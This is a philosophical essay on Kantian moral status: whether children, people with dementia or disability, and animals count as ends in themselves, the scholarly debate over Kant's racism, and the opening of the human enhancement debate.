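In *The problem of the Kantian line*, the philosopher Samuel Kahn argues that Wood's proposal to drop the personification principle does not achieve what Wood wants. Every being with rational nature is already a person, so deleting "in persons" from the instruction to respect rational nature in persons adds no new cases. An instruction to respect fragments of rational nature is different and needs its own argument.

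Kahn thinks this objection may apply only to Wood's wording, because Wood could say that fragments deserve respect. I think it also applies to Wood's underlying claim, because a fragment of something valuable need not have any value. The corner of a banknote, for example, can't be spent. Wood therefore has to explain why fragments of reason are different.

Kahn also objects that oxygen is a necessary condition of reason as we know it, and nobody thinks we should respect oxygen. He expects Wood to answer by putting more weight on fragments of reason than on its conditions, and by naming mental capacities that reason presupposes, such as the ability to suffer. This answer excludes oxygen, but it gives an odd account of why suffering is bad. A dog's toothache seems bad because it hurts, and it would hurt just as much if the ability to feel pain had nothing to do with reason.

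Kahn considers his most serious objection to be that Wood solves only half of the problem. Beings who don't count as persons are not bound by the moral law either. Kahn imagines a line that excluded everyone under eighteen. Adults and teenagers would then do nothing wrong by using each other for target practice. Wood's proposal restores the adults' duties but not the teenagers'.

The example is less damaging than it looks, because it relies on real seventeen-year-olds being able to reason and therefore having duties. If a two-year-old bites his sister, most people think he has hurt her but not that he has violated a duty. A theory that allows that people owe him a great deal while he does not yet owe them anything is stronger for it.

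### Keeping the line

Kahn prefers to keep Kant's criterion for who counts as a person and to argue that people still have moral reasons to treat those it excludes well. He offers four arguments about children, one about old age and one about profound intellectual disability.

| Ground for treating them well | Children | People with advanced dementia | People with profound intellectual disability | Standing it gives |
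|---|---|---|---|---|
| They learn to be persons by being treated as persons | Yes | No | No | "As if" |
| Nobody can be sure who is already, or still, a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | "As if" |
| They will become persons | Yes | No | No | A value of their own |
| Cruelty to them damages our character | Yes | Yes | Yes | "As if" |
| The person they used to be had interests | No | Yes | No | A claim of the earlier person |
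| Caring for them is part of a society's moral progress | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | No claim of their own |

In the argument from learning, growing up is like training as an opera singer, which takes both mature vocal cords and years of practice. Children likewise need practice in planning, sympathy and taking responsibility, which they get when adults treat them partly as persons. A parent who fears raising a criminal has a selfish reason to provide this training. Kahn adds moral reasons, such as the special duties of those who bring a child into the world and everyone's duty not to make the world worse.

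Kahn recommends treating all children as persons because nobody knows exactly when a child becomes one. Kahn compares this to a basket of white beads that all look alike, one of which is a natural pearl. A sensible person would keep the whole basket safe. Like Guyer's wager about free beings, this argument works only while there is real doubt, and hardly anyone thinks a newborn can already set ends through reason.

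The argument from character applies Kant's reasoning about cruelty to animals to children, who resemble persons closely.

Kahn admits that all three arguments recommend a kind of play-acting. We would treat a baby as if she were valuable because of what she may become with training, because she might already be a person, or because of what cruelty would do to us. He says that if Kant's ethics could offer nothing better, we would have good reason to look for another ethical theory.

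Kahn therefore relies most on the argument from potential. A freshwater pearl takes two to seven years to grow, and a farmer will treat an oyster one month from harvest with far more care than one whose pearl has just begun to form. Kahn thinks children are valuable in the same direct way, because they are so close to being persons. The comparison suits ten-year-olds better than newborns, who are more like the oyster whose pearl has just begun to form. It also shows at most that children have some value, since the potential to become something does not usually bring the standing that comes with being it. A medical student, for example, may not prescribe drugs just because she will be a doctor in a few years. Besides, the farmer values the oyster for the price of its pearl, and Kant's persons are supposed to have a worth that is not a price.

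### Old age and profound disability

Arguments from potential do not cover people with advanced dementia, who will not become persons again, so for them Kahn appeals to the persons they used to be. He starts by observing that someone's interests can suffer without their knowing it. In his example, Jack wants his wife Jill to be faithful, and she is secretly having an affair. Jack is happy, but his interest in her fidelity is not satisfied, even if he never finds out.

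Kahn then asks how anything done now could affect a person whose reason is gone. He answers with the idea of a Cambridge change, in which what is true of a thing changes though the thing itself need not. Every time a man shaves, for example, it becomes true of Kant that one more shave has taken place since his death, though nothing happens to Kant. Similarly, what people do to a patient today can make it true of her earlier self that others disregarded her interests.

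Suppose you promise your grandmother, while her mind is clear, that you will look after her. You keep the promise until she stops recognizing you. Then you stop visiting, although you have the time and money, and she dies of thirst and hunger. Kahn says you have wronged the woman she used to be. He thinks you would have wronged her even without the promise, because people generally have an interest in not being abused in their old age, and disregarding that interest for no reason is disrespectful.

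The argument explains well why such neglect seems like a betrayal. But it makes the patient's protection depend on what someone else wanted, which can conflict with what the patient wants now. A lifelong vegetarian who no longer remembers her principles may now love sausages. Her earlier self has an interest in her not getting any, and on Kahn's account her present pleasure has no weight of its own. Neither does her present pain, though his arguments from uncertainty and character give her carers other reasons to prevent it.

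Profoundly disabled people have the weakest protection in Kahn's scheme because they have neither children's potential to reason nor a rational past. Some philosophers protect them by saying that reason belongs to human nature, or is normal for the human species. Kahn replies that nobody has explained why the relevant group should be the species, rather than animals as a whole or profoundly disabled people, for whom reason is not normal. He adds that a mouse who could reason would lack standing on this view, because mice normally can't. This is a good objection to any proposal that bases dignity on species membership, including Ibáñez and Orozco's 2025 proposal.

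Kahn adds an argument of his own, based on a remark credited to Gandhi that a nation's moral progress can be judged by how it treats its animals. Kahn extends this to disabled people. He argues that we have a duty to promote our society's moral progress, and that treating disabled people with care is one way to do so. But treating them with care counts as moral progress only if we already have a moral reason to do it, and the argument was supposed to supply that reason.

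Kahn does not share the view that profoundly disabled people deserve the respect owed to fully rational beings. He accepts that duties to them, and to people with dementia, are less strict than duties to children. His defence of the line thus covers every human group he considers, and perhaps animals, but gives none of them equal status.

### Korsgaard on what we value in ourselves

Korsgaard originally argued from the fact that we value our own ends to the conclusion that all rational beings are ends in themselves. She extended this argument to animals in her lecture *Fellow Creatures* (2004) and stated it more clearly in 2012.

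Korsgaard begins by separating two senses of Kant's term "end in itself". In the active sense, an end in itself is a being who can make laws for others by choosing. In the passive sense, it is a being whose good others must treat as good absolutely, not merely as good for that being. Kant assumed that only beings of the active kind could be ends in the passive sense. In the lecture, Korsgaard uses a political example to show that this does not follow. Suppose only men can vote, and they pass a law that guarantees free speech to everyone. A woman had no part in making the law, but if a man tries to silence her, she has a claim against him under it.

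The next question is who is covered by the law that people make when they choose their ends. Korsgaard gives the example of someone who decides to grow vegetables. His decision commits him to weeding the garden even when he doesn't feel like it, and when he weeds, he is respecting his own choice. But respect for his choice can't have been why he decided to have a garden, because he hadn't yet made a choice to respect. His only reason was that a garden would be good for him. In treating this as a reason, he valued himself as a being for whom things can be good or bad.

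Korsgaard argues that things can be good or bad for a sheep from its own point of view, because it can suffer or enjoy what happens to it, as people can. Things can be good or bad for a car only because people have a use for it. A plant has needs of its own, but it can't feel whether they are met. Korsgaard adds that much of what people value, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain and fear, is good for them because they are animals, not because they are rational. She concludes that anyone who makes rational choices is committed to regarding every animal that can suffer or enjoy what happens to it as an end in itself.

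Korsgaard has a reply to Kant's argument that only a being with a will can put anyone under an obligation. She says that on Kant's theory, your will can bind me morally only because the law of my own will requires me to respect your choices. If that law also requires me to treat creatures who can suffer as ends, a sheep can obligate me through its nature, though not through its will. So in the 2013 paper, she says that people must claim two kinds of standing, one as persons and a separate one for their animal nature. A being must be able to reason to have obligations, because it makes no sense to assign duties to something that can't work out what it ought to do. It does not follow that a being must be able to reason for others to have obligations to it. If this is right, Kahn was wrong to expect responsibility and value to go together.

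### Power and the common earth

Kant held that a state may use force only to protect freedom, so he might still have denied animals legal rights. Korsgaard answers from his account of property. Kant thought that individuals could claim land only if human beings first possessed the earth in common. On his view, everyone has a right to be wherever nature or chance has placed them, and to use the earth's resources to live. Korsgaard points out that animals are also placed in the world without choosing it and must live off it. She considers it arbitrary to leave them out unless one accepts a religious doctrine that God gave the earth to humans. If nobody possessed the earth in common, humans control animals only because they have the power to, without any right to do so.

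Korsgaard compares this with David Hume's example of rational creatures so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume says that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, because justice exists only where it is useful to both sides. Korsgaard objects that, on this view, a small group that gained control of a weapon capable of destroying cities would owe no justice to anyone else. Kant's theory avoids this result because he thinks it is wrong in itself for one being to live entirely at another's mercy, even if the stronger one behaves well. Korsgaard thinks human beings, organized through their laws, have this kind of power over individual animals, and that only legal protection for the animals could correct this.

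She leaves the list of animal rights open, but suggests that domestic animals have a right not to starve and that people have no right to animals' bodies. She doesn't propose that animals should own land. Her conclusion is easier to accept for cows and dogs than for wild animals, because some wild animals can live only by eating others.

### Infants and whole lives

Korsgaard includes infants for a different reason than she includes animals. In the 2004 lecture, she says that babies, people with dementia and most people with severe mental disabilities are rational beings, though some of them reason badly and others are at a stage of life when reason is undeveloped or no longer works. Her only defence of this claim there is the remark that "child" names a stage in a person's life, not a type of person.

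In *Fellow Creatures: Our Obligations to the Other Animals* (2018), Korsgaard argues that moral standing belongs to the subject of a whole life, at least for creatures with enough mental unity over time to have one. On her view, a six-week-old infant is a human being who may one day be sixty, not a separate being whose capacities we could compare with a sheep's.

She makes a different argument for those who will never reason. Reason, she says, is a way of functioning, unlike blue eyes, which a creature could have or lack while everything else about it stayed the same. A sheep gets along well without reason because instinct guides its behavior, but human beings with damaged reason can't simply live by instinct. On this view, they are rational creatures who have trouble functioning as such, and others should take account of their condition without treating them as a different kind of animal.

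The argument from whole lives works well for ordinary infants and people with dementia. It is simpler than Kahn's appeal to an earlier self, since a grandmother who once reasoned and no longer does is the same subject, with the same standing, throughout her life. The argument from functioning is less secure. If a girl's brain could never have supported reasoning, one can call her a rational creature only by looking at how other humans function, which again raises Kahn's question of why the species should be the relevant group.

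But Korsgaard's account depends less on this point than Kain's or Kahn's does. If Korsgaard is wrong about the girl's reason, the girl is still an end in herself on her account, as long as the girl can suffer or enjoy anything. The account would then exclude only human beings who never have any experiences, such as babies born without most of the brain.

### What the 2018 book claims

As Sebo (2019) summarizes the book, Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must value all sentient beings as ends. Sentient beings are those that have experiences that feel good or bad to them.

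In Korsgaard's view, persons and other animals have different claims. A person can demand that others leave her free to run her own life, while an animal can claim treatment consistent with its good. Birch reports that Korsgaard sees no reason to imitate the respect people owe to autonomous beings when dealing with animals. But the standing she gives animals is not obviously lower than that of persons. She argues that it makes almost no sense to rank what is good for humans above what is good for other animals, because whatever is good is good for some creature.

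Korsgaard thinks people may not kill animals for food or use them in scientific experiments, but she accepts guide dogs and pets. By these standards, a farmer might be able to keep sheep for their wool if they lived well, but he could not eat them. Korsgaard also lets owners neuter their pets, on the ground that a good life can make up for the loss. Birch sees a tension here and asks why a farmer could not say the same about a pasture-raised lamb whose life is good but short.

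Birch's main objection is that Korsgaard's argument doesn't show that rational agents must value themselves as sentient beings. He grants that acting rationally may require me to value myself as a rational being. I can also value myself as a sentient being, and most people do, but her examples don't show that I must. An orthodox Kantian could value food, comfort and freedom from pain only because they sustain the ability to reason. Sex for pleasure is harder to explain this way, but nobody has to regard it as good, and Kant didn't. Birch compares such an agent to the Vulcans of *Star Trek*, who are austere but still capable of rational action.

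Birch also doubts an earlier step in Korsgaard's argument, that a rational agent must take an end to be good before choosing it. He thinks someone could judge that eating a cake was bad, eat it anyway, and be no less rational.

I think Birch is right that the argument does not bind every possible reasoner, but it has more force against actual people, because hardly anyone values comfort only as a means to clear thinking. An amateur cellist expects her neighbour to put up with her scales because playing makes her happy. A man with a broken leg wants painkillers because it hurts, not because the pain interferes with his deliberations. If they think others should care about this, they need to explain why nobody should care about the same thing in a sheep. The sheep's inability to reason does not seem to explain it, since the man's ability to reason was not why his pain mattered.

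Korsgaard's revision also changes why the farmer is protected. On Kant's view, his protection depends entirely on his meeting a standard of rationality that excludes the sheep. If Korsgaard is right, he has a further claim that he shares with the sheep, and a being that reasoned far better than he does could not dismiss that claim by citing his weaker reasoning.

### Cholbi's duty to promote animal welfare

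Cholbi reaches a similar conclusion about animals without deriving it from rational choice. He starts from Kant's distinction between unconditioned and conditioned goods. Only a good will is unconditioned, meaning good in all circumstances. Courage, wealth and happiness are conditioned goods, which are good only when accompanied by a good will. A burglar's courage, for example, is not good because it makes him more dangerous.

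Kant assumes that every good is either a good will or something whose goodness depends on a good will. Cholbi thinks animal welfare is neither. When a cheetah hunts gazelles and defends its territory, its life goes well for it, regardless of whether anyone's will is good or bad. Human happiness can corrupt the person who pursues it or come to someone who doesn't deserve it, but an animal's welfare can't corrupt the animal or be undeserved. Cholbi concludes that animal welfare is good for its own sake and an end in itself, and that the Formula of Humanity should protect both humanity and the animal capacity to flourish or suffer.

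From this, Cholbi concludes that people have a direct duty to promote the welfare of animals, one they owe to the animals themselves. It is an imperfect duty, like the duty to help other people, so everyone must make animal welfare one of their aims, but nobody has to rescue every mistreated animal. The duty rules out hurting animals for entertainment, doing painful experiments on them when there are painless alternatives, and raising them for food in miserable conditions. Unlike Korsgaard, Cholbi does not require people to give up meat.

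He admits that he has no positive argument for moving from the goodness of animal welfare to a duty to promote it, and can only say that moral agents ought to respond appropriately to what is good. This will not persuade someone who holds that all value comes from rational choice. But most people are more certain that a dog's suffering is bad than of any theory about what choosing presupposes, so it may be wiser to start from the suffering.

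Cholbi gives animals a lower status than persons. He says animal welfare has a price, in Kant's sense, while persons have dignity. On his view, people may therefore trade the welfare of some animals against the greater welfare of others. For example, they may cull deer to protect a forest's balance of species or sterilize stray cats, but they may never do these things to human beings for the same reasons.

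Critics might object that such a duty is only a duty to increase welfare in general, not a duty to any particular animal. Cholbi replies that a duty to an animal can be outweighed and still be a duty to that animal. This seems correct about conflicts, but replacement is harder to deal with. A farmer who painlessly slaughters a contented flock every autumn and breeds an equally contented one every spring may leave as much welfare in the world as before. If the value lies in the welfare and not in the sheep, as Cholbi says, it is hard to see how the farmer has wronged the sheep he killed.

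Cholbi's view, which gives animals a lower status than persons, has an advantage in emergencies. He describes a hiker with a rifle who finds a bear attacking a child and can stop it only by killing it. Almost everyone thinks the hiker may shoot. Cholbi can explain why, because on his view the child's rational will has dignity and the bear's welfare does not. Korsgaard seems to have more trouble with this case, since she doubts that the good of one kind of creature can be more important than the good of another.

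But Cholbi's explanation depends on the child having a rational will. If the child in the woods will never be able to reason, the same standard seems to give her welfare a price too, and the hiker would have to weigh her against the bear. To avoid this, Cholbi could add Kain's claim that the child has freedom despite her disability, or Korsgaard's claim that the child is a rational creature who cannot function as one. The intermediate dignity that Medjie proposes for such people would also let the hiker shoot the bear. But it would rank human beings, so if the bear were attacking two children and only one could reason, the hiker would have grounds to save that one.

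## The dispute over whether Kant counted non-white people as persons, 1995 to 2025

The political philosopher Charles Mills argued that Kant already had a middle category like the one Medjie proposes, and put non-white people in it. If he was right, Kant did not have them in mind when he wrote that nobody may use a person merely as a means. Most Kant scholars think that Kant's principles did cover non-white people, and that he contradicted himself when he ranked the races and accepted slavery. The two sides have argued for about thirty years over largely the same texts.

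### Full persons only

The dispute took shape after Eze's essay *The Color of Reason* (1997), which first appeared in 1995. Eze objected to treating anthropology as a minor part of Kant's work. Kant gave 72 courses on anthropology and physical geography, compared with 54 on logic and 28 on moral philosophy.

Eze begins with Kant's *Anthropology*, where a human being is a person because they can think of themselves as an "I" and can will. On his reading, Kant also thinks people have to achieve their humanity. They begin as animals capable of reason and must make themselves rational by forming a character on principles they choose. Eze then turns to Kant's teaching on geography, where Kant presents other peoples as following custom without ever reflecting on it. He concludes that for Kant they cannot develop character, "presumably because they lack adequate self-consciousness and rational will".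 On this account of personhood, people who lack a rational will are not fully persons.

Eze's argument is weakest at the word "presumably", where he supplies the link himself. People who follow their customs without examining them may still be able to examine them, and most Europeans of Kant's day probably followed theirs unexamined too. Eze also held that race was a transcendental concept for Kant, roughly one that the mind brings to experience instead of learning from it. Thomas Hill and Bernard Boxill argued against this, as did Robert Louden, and McNulty notes that Mills sided with them.

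Mills reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, which he developed in 1997 and 2005 and defended against critics in *Kant and Race, Redux* (Mills 2014). He compares the claim that all human beings, whatever their race, are full persons with the claim that Black people and Native Americans are natural slaves. Mills thinks anyone of minimal intelligence would notice that these conflict, so Kant can hardly have missed it. He infers that Kant must have meant the first claim more narrowly, to cover only full persons. Mills argues that Black people and Native Americans, as Kant described them, did not reach "the threshold of normative equality" and were therefore sub-persons. He admits that this category is his own reconstruction and that Kant never openly proclaims it.

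Mills thinks that when Kant wrote about all persons, he excluded non-white people without saying so. Similarly, a landlady might announce that everyone in the house dines at seven, although her maid always eats alone in the kitchen. She has probably not contradicted herself, because she never meant "everyone" to include the maid.

Kant's universal phrases sometimes left people out. In an undated note that Kleingeld cites, Kant says he is asking whether the human species as a whole makes progress, which it can do "even if some of them lag behind". But this claim is about a group, whereas the Formula of Humanity concerns each person separately. Kant also took unusual care to remove limits from his moral principles, extending them to angels and other non-human rational beings. If he left anyone out, he probably did so because he thought they did not reason well enough, not because he had a narrower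 principle in mind.

### A universalist who contradicted himself

In her 2007 reply, Kleingeld argues that Mills reads a modern notion of personhood into Kant. The *Groundwork* passage on ends in themselves is about "a human being, and in general every rational being". Kant treats human beings as one kind of rational being, so whoever is human is a person. To show that Kant excluded non-white people, Mills would have to show that Kant denied they were human, and Mills agrees that Kant did not. Kleingeld concludes that Kant was an inconsistent universalist, whose views on race contradicted principles that applied to everyone.

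Some scholars who share this conclusion think the racism is easy to remove. Louden advises philosophers to focus on Kant's theory, which he considers stronger than Kant's prejudices. Hill and Boxill would correct only some false factual beliefs and inessential conclusions. Kleingeld thinks this underestimates the problem, because a writer's racism can affect which problems he takes up as well as what he says about them. In the 1780s Kant had a theory of how states should deal with one another but no account of what they owed to people on other continents. He added one only in the 1790s, under the heading of cosmopolitan right. Deleting the racist sentences from his earlier work would not have supplied that account. Kleingeld (2019) therefore looks for an alternative to both setting Kant's prejudices aside and rewriting his principles in unequal terms.

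By 2024 Kleingeld's account of the contradiction had moved closer to Mills's. She says that when Kant stated his principles for all human beings, he was abstracting from assumptions about race that led him to restrict their application. She warns readers not to infer from the Formula of Humanity that he condemned racial slavery. Mills and Kleingeld therefore agree that Kant did not extend the full protection of his principles to everyone. Mills thinks the restriction is part of what the principles meant, while Kleingeld thinks it lies in how Kant applied them.

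Mills could still ask how Kant failed to notice the inconsistency. Lucy Allais, writing in 2016, accepts that it is dramatic and treats it as a sign that racism can run so deep in a person's beliefs, and resist evidence so well, that the person misses even obvious contradictions. This is more believable than Mills's assumption that a great philosopher would have spotted the problem. Kant remarks in the *Groundwork* (4:424) that people who break a moral rule usually want it to stand, with an exception for themselves.

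### Whether he changed his mind

Kleingeld thinks Kant resolved the contradiction in the mid-1790s by giving up the ranking. She points to his defence of colonized peoples and to smaller revisions. In 1792 he told students that nature's purpose would be lost if people of mixed race became common, but in the *Anthropology* of 1798 he counted the fusion of races among nature's aims. In 1795 he credited Native Americans with the same military courage as medieval knights, although he had long called them weak and inert.

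Robert Bernasconi has opposed this account from the start. In *Will the real Kant please stand up* (2003), he complains that philosophers avoid the racism of thinkers such as Locke and Kant more often than they address it. He had found no statement by Kant calling for the abolition of slavery or the slave trade. When Kleingeld cited the drafts in which Kant condemns the trade, Bernasconi answered in 2011 that protecting Black people under cosmopolitan right does not imply that the races have equal capacities.

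Lu-Adler reduces Kleingeld's case to two premises, that the late Kant rejected slavery, the slave trade and colonialism, and that if he did, he must have become a racial egalitarian. She accepts that he turned against colonialism but finds no condemnation of slavery as an institution. She also doubts the second premise. Following Inés Valdez, she thinks Kant worried that rivalry over colonies would make peace in Europe impossible. She adds that assigning each race a fixed character that excludes it from something is racist even without a ranking, and that Kant did this when he excluded Indigenous Americans from civil society and Indians from science.

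The disagreement is partly about how to read one sentence in Kant's drafts. He writes that the slave trade violates the hospitality of Black peoples and "becomes it even more for Europe by its consequences". Lu-Adler takes him to be worried about harm to Europe. Kleingeld replies that "it" refers to the violation, so Kant is accusing Europe of further wrongs. Kant then lists people buried at the bottom of the sea, ravaged coasts and whole peoples slowly starving. The list supports Kleingeld's reading, because it would be a strange way to illustrate damage to European interests.

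Kant never withdrew the ranking, but Kleingeld points out that he seldom announced changes of mind. She also argues that he had justified European rule by saying that other races could not govern themselves, so he must have dropped this justification when he condemned that rule. Bernasconi is right that this does not quite follow, because someone can believe that a people is bad at governing itself and still think it wrong to conquer them.

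Kant's late texts are better evidence on whether he counted non-white peoples as persons. He required settlers to make an honest contract with the Khoikhoi, so he treated their consent as mattering, and no one needs a contract with an animal. He could require this without thinking that the Khoikhoi were as able as Europeans. However, the late texts are weaker evidence of his views in the 1780s, and McNulty, who defends Mills, limits his own interpretation to Kant's views up to 1794.

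### Three levels of abstraction

In her book *Kant, Race, and Racism* (2023), Lu-Adler denies that Kant contradicted himself. As Kleingeld reports the argument, Kant considers human beings at three levels of abstraction. In physical geography, he studies embodied people in particular places and times. In anthropology, he leaves those details out and considers humans as free agents who have yet to perfect themselves. In pure moral philosophy, he considers them merely as rational beings. Lu-Adler infers that his defence of slavery and his moral principles are consistent because they concern different things.

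Kleingeld raises three objections. The first is that a description that leaves out some of a thing's features still applies to that thing. If the three conceptions are levels of abstraction, the most abstract one must be contained in the others. A theorem about triangles, for example, leaves out what they are made of but still holds for a triangular sail. Likewise, whatever is true of rational beings as such is true of rational beings with bodies.

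Kleingeld also points out that Lu-Adler discusses only the *Groundwork*, whereas in the *Metaphysics of Morals* Kant explicitly applies moral principles to human beings.

Kleingeld's most important objection is that even the *Groundwork* is about embodied people. Lu-Adler relies on Kant's statement that the principle of morality comes from the concept of a rational being as such (4:411–412). Kleingeld replies that this statement is about the source of the principle's authority, not about whom the principle addresses. Kant begins and ends the book with ordinary people who have desires as well as reason. A purely rational being would never be tempted to borrow money on a false promise, so Kant's examples would make no sense if he were writing only about such beings.

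These objections defeat the claim that the two theories have different subjects. Lu-Adler's distinction still matters, though, because a principle about rational beings does not specify which beings are rational. To apply his principle, Kant needed factual beliefs about people, and he took many of his beliefs about people outside Europe from his geography and anthropology. If those beliefs excluded some human beings from the principle, there would be no contradiction, and Mills would be right.

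### McNulty's argument from culture

McNulty tries to show that Kant's own definitions do place them outside it. The argument has six steps.

1. In Kant's technical sense, culture is an aptitude for achieving whatever ends one chooses. There are also particular cultures, such as those of taste and memory, each of which is an aptitude for ends of one kind.
2. Kant denied Indigenous Americans any culture and allowed Black people only the "culture of servants". McNulty takes this to be an aptitude for achieving ends that a master sets. If Kant had meant skill at physical work, he had other terms for it.
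3. Kant therefore thought that neither group could set its own ends.
4. He thought that racial traits were hereditary and permanent, so neither group would ever acquire this ability.
5. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:391–392), he says that the capacity to set oneself an end, "any end whatsoever", is what distinguishes humanity from animality.
6. Humanity in this moral sense is what the Formula of Humanity protects. People who permanently lack it do not have the worth of ends in themselves.

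Kant need not have drawn this conclusion himself. McNulty's claim is that he was committed to it.

The third step is the hardest to defend. Allais wrote in 2016 that there is "simply no evidence" that Kant denied non-white people the capacity to set ends or act for reasons. She thinks people can act for reasons without culture and without governing themselves well. McNulty answers that Allais takes culture to mean a way of life, and that her objection fails when the term is used in Kant's technical sense.

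This reply does not fully answer her, because in the passage McNulty relies on, Kant distinguishes setting an end from being able to achieve it. For Kant, the capacity to set ends makes us human, and we then have a duty to acquire culture, the ability to achieve them. A boy who decides to build a boat but does not know how has set an end that he lacks the culture to achieve. McNulty is right that nobody can acquire culture without being able to set ends, but it does not follow that people without culture cannot set them.

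McNulty also supports the third step with Kant's claims that Black people cannot lead themselves and that Indigenous Americans are so indifferent that neither promises nor threats affect them. McNulty infers that, for Kant, nothing strikes Indigenous Americans as worth pursuing. An inability to set ends would also explain why Kant thought they could never acquire any culture. This is a reasonable explanation of what Kant wrote about Indigenous Americans.

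The argument works less well for Black people. In a footnote of 1788, Kant repeats Tobin's claim that freed slaves gave up the trades they had learned and became hawkers, poor innkeepers, servants, fishermen and hunters. McNulty reads this as a picture of people who drift because nobody directs them. But a man who opens an inn has set himself an end. Kant seems to be complaining that freed people chose the wrong ends, and he could not have complained of that if he thought they were unable to choose any.

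### Two senses of "human"

Kleingeld's main objection to Mills was that Kant counts all races as human. Mills replied that she confuses being biologically human with having humanity in the moral sense, which requires the capacity to set ends, and McNulty develops this reply. Two people can pass Kant's fertility test for belonging to one species even if only one of them can set ends.

McNulty offers two examples from Kant's own work. The first is people with severe mental disabilities, whose condition Kant calls an absence of soul, although he may only be playing on words. The second is children, who according to Kant's lectures on education need discipline to turn their animal nature into human nature (9:441). Although white children grow up, McNulty thinks their case is otherwise close to what Kant says about Black people and Indigenous Americans.

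The distinction between the two senses is sound, and it shows that membership of the species does not by itself make someone a person. But Kleingeld also based her view on the fact that Kant attributes reason to human beings as such. Kant's view of children supports her, since he calls a child a person from birth, before it has had any discipline or can set ends. In Reflexion 1520, the note with his fullest ranking of the races, he even calls Black people children. If he meant the comparison seriously, it implies that they are persons in need of guidance.

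McNulty could reply that children have this status only because they will develop. But if Kain is right, an inborn predisposition is enough, even if it never develops. Since Kant thought that all races share the same germs for perfection, people he expected never to set ends would still be persons. McNulty's sixth step would then fail for the same reason that Kant can count severely disabled people as persons. Being counted as a person would have been little comfort to anyone enslaved, because Kant could hold this view and still tell his students that some people were fit only to be slaves.

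### How much equal dignity rules out

In *Kant's Racism as a Philosophical Problem* (2023), Laurenz Ramsauer questions the assumption, shared by both camps, that Kant's racism obviously conflicts with his moral theory. Ramsauer points out that Kant ranks the races by talent and temperament but never literally denies that anyone is a person. Kant also did not think that equal moral status required equal political rights, since he counted women as persons but denied them the vote. Ramsauer concludes that Kant may have been consistent, because he gave everyone equal dignity but conceived of dignity so abstractly that it ruled out very little. This would be a more serious problem for Kantians than a contradiction, because the fault would lie in Kant's theory as well as in Kant himself.

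Slavery is a difficulty for this view. Ramsauer grants that nobody can treat a person as a living tool and also as an end. Kant remarked that Black people and Indigenous Americans serve only as slaves, but Ramsauer reads this as a low opinion of their abilities, not a defence of slavery. He cites a note from the 1770s in which Kant calls rule over slaves an evil that must one day end. In 1764 Kant had written that a virtuous person hates all shackles, from the golden ones worn at court to the irons of the galley slave.

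These passages make it less likely that Kant had a settled doctrine of natural slavery. But they are hard to reconcile with his geography lecture on choosing and seizing African slaves. There he describes, with no sign of disapproval, treatment that the Formula of Humanity forbids. So Kleingeld seems right that Kant contradicted himself about slavery.

Ramsauer's argument is more convincing about lesser forms of subordination. The Formula of Humanity does not settle who should vote, hold office or attend a university. A colonial governor could believe that the people he ruled had full dignity and still keep them under guardianship for generations because he thought they could not manage their own affairs. To refute him, critics would need evidence about the abilities of the people he ruled, or an argument that persons have a right to govern themselves even if they do it badly.

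### The principle and who satisfies it

A moral principle can be unfair in itself, as one that reserved respect for white people would be, or people can apply a fair principle unfairly. A principle that requires respect for everyone who can set ends does not itself reserve respect for white people, but people who believe that only white people can set ends will apply it as though it did.

Literacy tests for voters in the American South show how this works. The same test was supposed to apply to everyone, but registrars passed white applicants who could barely read and failed Black applicants who read well. Every applicant who passed got one vote, however well he read, but this equality was useless to a man whom the registrar had failed.

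Mills wrote in 2005 that Kant made whiteness a prerequisite for full personhood. This could mean that Kant thought whiteness itself mattered, in which case his principle was at fault. But Kant warned against basing the moral law on any peculiarity of human nature (4:425), and skin colour would be an even narrower basis. It could also mean that Kant treated whiteness as a sign of the capacity that personhood requires. McNulty's argument is of this second kind, because it depends on what Kant believed about people's ability to set ends. If this second reading of Mills is right, he and Kleingeld both think Kant misjudged non-white people, but they disagree about whether Kant placed them below the threshold for being a person, or above it but fit for subordination.

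A capacity threshold protects people who meet it from being ranked below those with greater capacity, but not from being wrongly judged to fall short of it. In Rawls's comparison, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, but someone could still mistakenly mark one of them as outside. A threshold can also make such mistakes more harmful. If status rose gradually with capacity, someone whose ability others slightly underrated would lose a little status, but under a threshold the same person could lose all of it.

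Lowering the threshold of rational capacity for personhood helps only if people judge honestly who meets it. Kant set it low in his 1786 essay. His mistake about Black people came from how he handled evidence, as when he relied on Tobin and dismissed the African carpenter's remark because of the man's colour. If a man's colour counts against whatever he says, he cannot prove by speaking that he can reason, and appealing the judgment would not help because his arguments would be dismissed in the same way.

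Korsgaard's criterion protects every creature that can suffer, but it would not remove the problem entirely, because people can misjudge suffering too. Eze quotes another scholar's report that Kant advised flogging Black people with a split cane because he thought their skin was too thick for a whip to hurt them enough. Still, it is harder to deny that someone suffers at all than to deny that he reasons well, since even someone giving that advice assumes that the person being beaten feels pain.

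Both Mills and Kleingeld wanted to keep Kant's principle and correct the way people apply it. In *Black Radical Kantianism* (2017), Mills starts from a society that has treated white people as persons and Black people as sub-persons, and asks what respect for oneself and others requires there. Kleingeld points out that Kant's ideas of human dignity and of not using people merely as means have greatly influenced struggles against slavery and colonialism. Many readers who took up these ideas did not know how racist Kant was. They thought he was writing about all human beings, so they applied his principle to people he had not protected.

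## Whether enhanced beings could outrank persons

Kant's ranking of races depended on false beliefs about how well people outside Europe could reason, so his critics could answer it by correcting those beliefs. That answer would not work against beings who really did reason far better than humans. Philosophers have discussed such beings since 2009 in the debate on human enhancement, which means deliberately enlarging people's capacities, for instance by altering genes. Suppose that several generations of enhancement produced descendants who surpassed present-day people by as much as people surpass sheep. By the discounting argument, they could rank a farmer below themselves for the same reason he ranks his sheep below him. Philosophers use the term "post-person" for a hypothetical being whose capacities give it a higher moral status than persons.

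### Equality above the line

The debate began with *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), in which the philosopher Allen Buchanan doubted that post-persons are possible. He treats moral status as comparative, so a rat and a child may both matter morally in their own right while the child has the higher status. Buchanan assumes that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status, which he calls the moral equality assumption.

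His reason for accepting it is broadly Kantian. On this view, a person is a being with the capacity to be accountable for reasons, which means it can offer reasons to others, consider theirs and answer for what it does. A man who parks across his neighbour's drive can listen to her complaint and move the car, or explain that he is helping someone who has collapsed. She can chase away a dog lying in the same place, but she can't expect it to justify being there.

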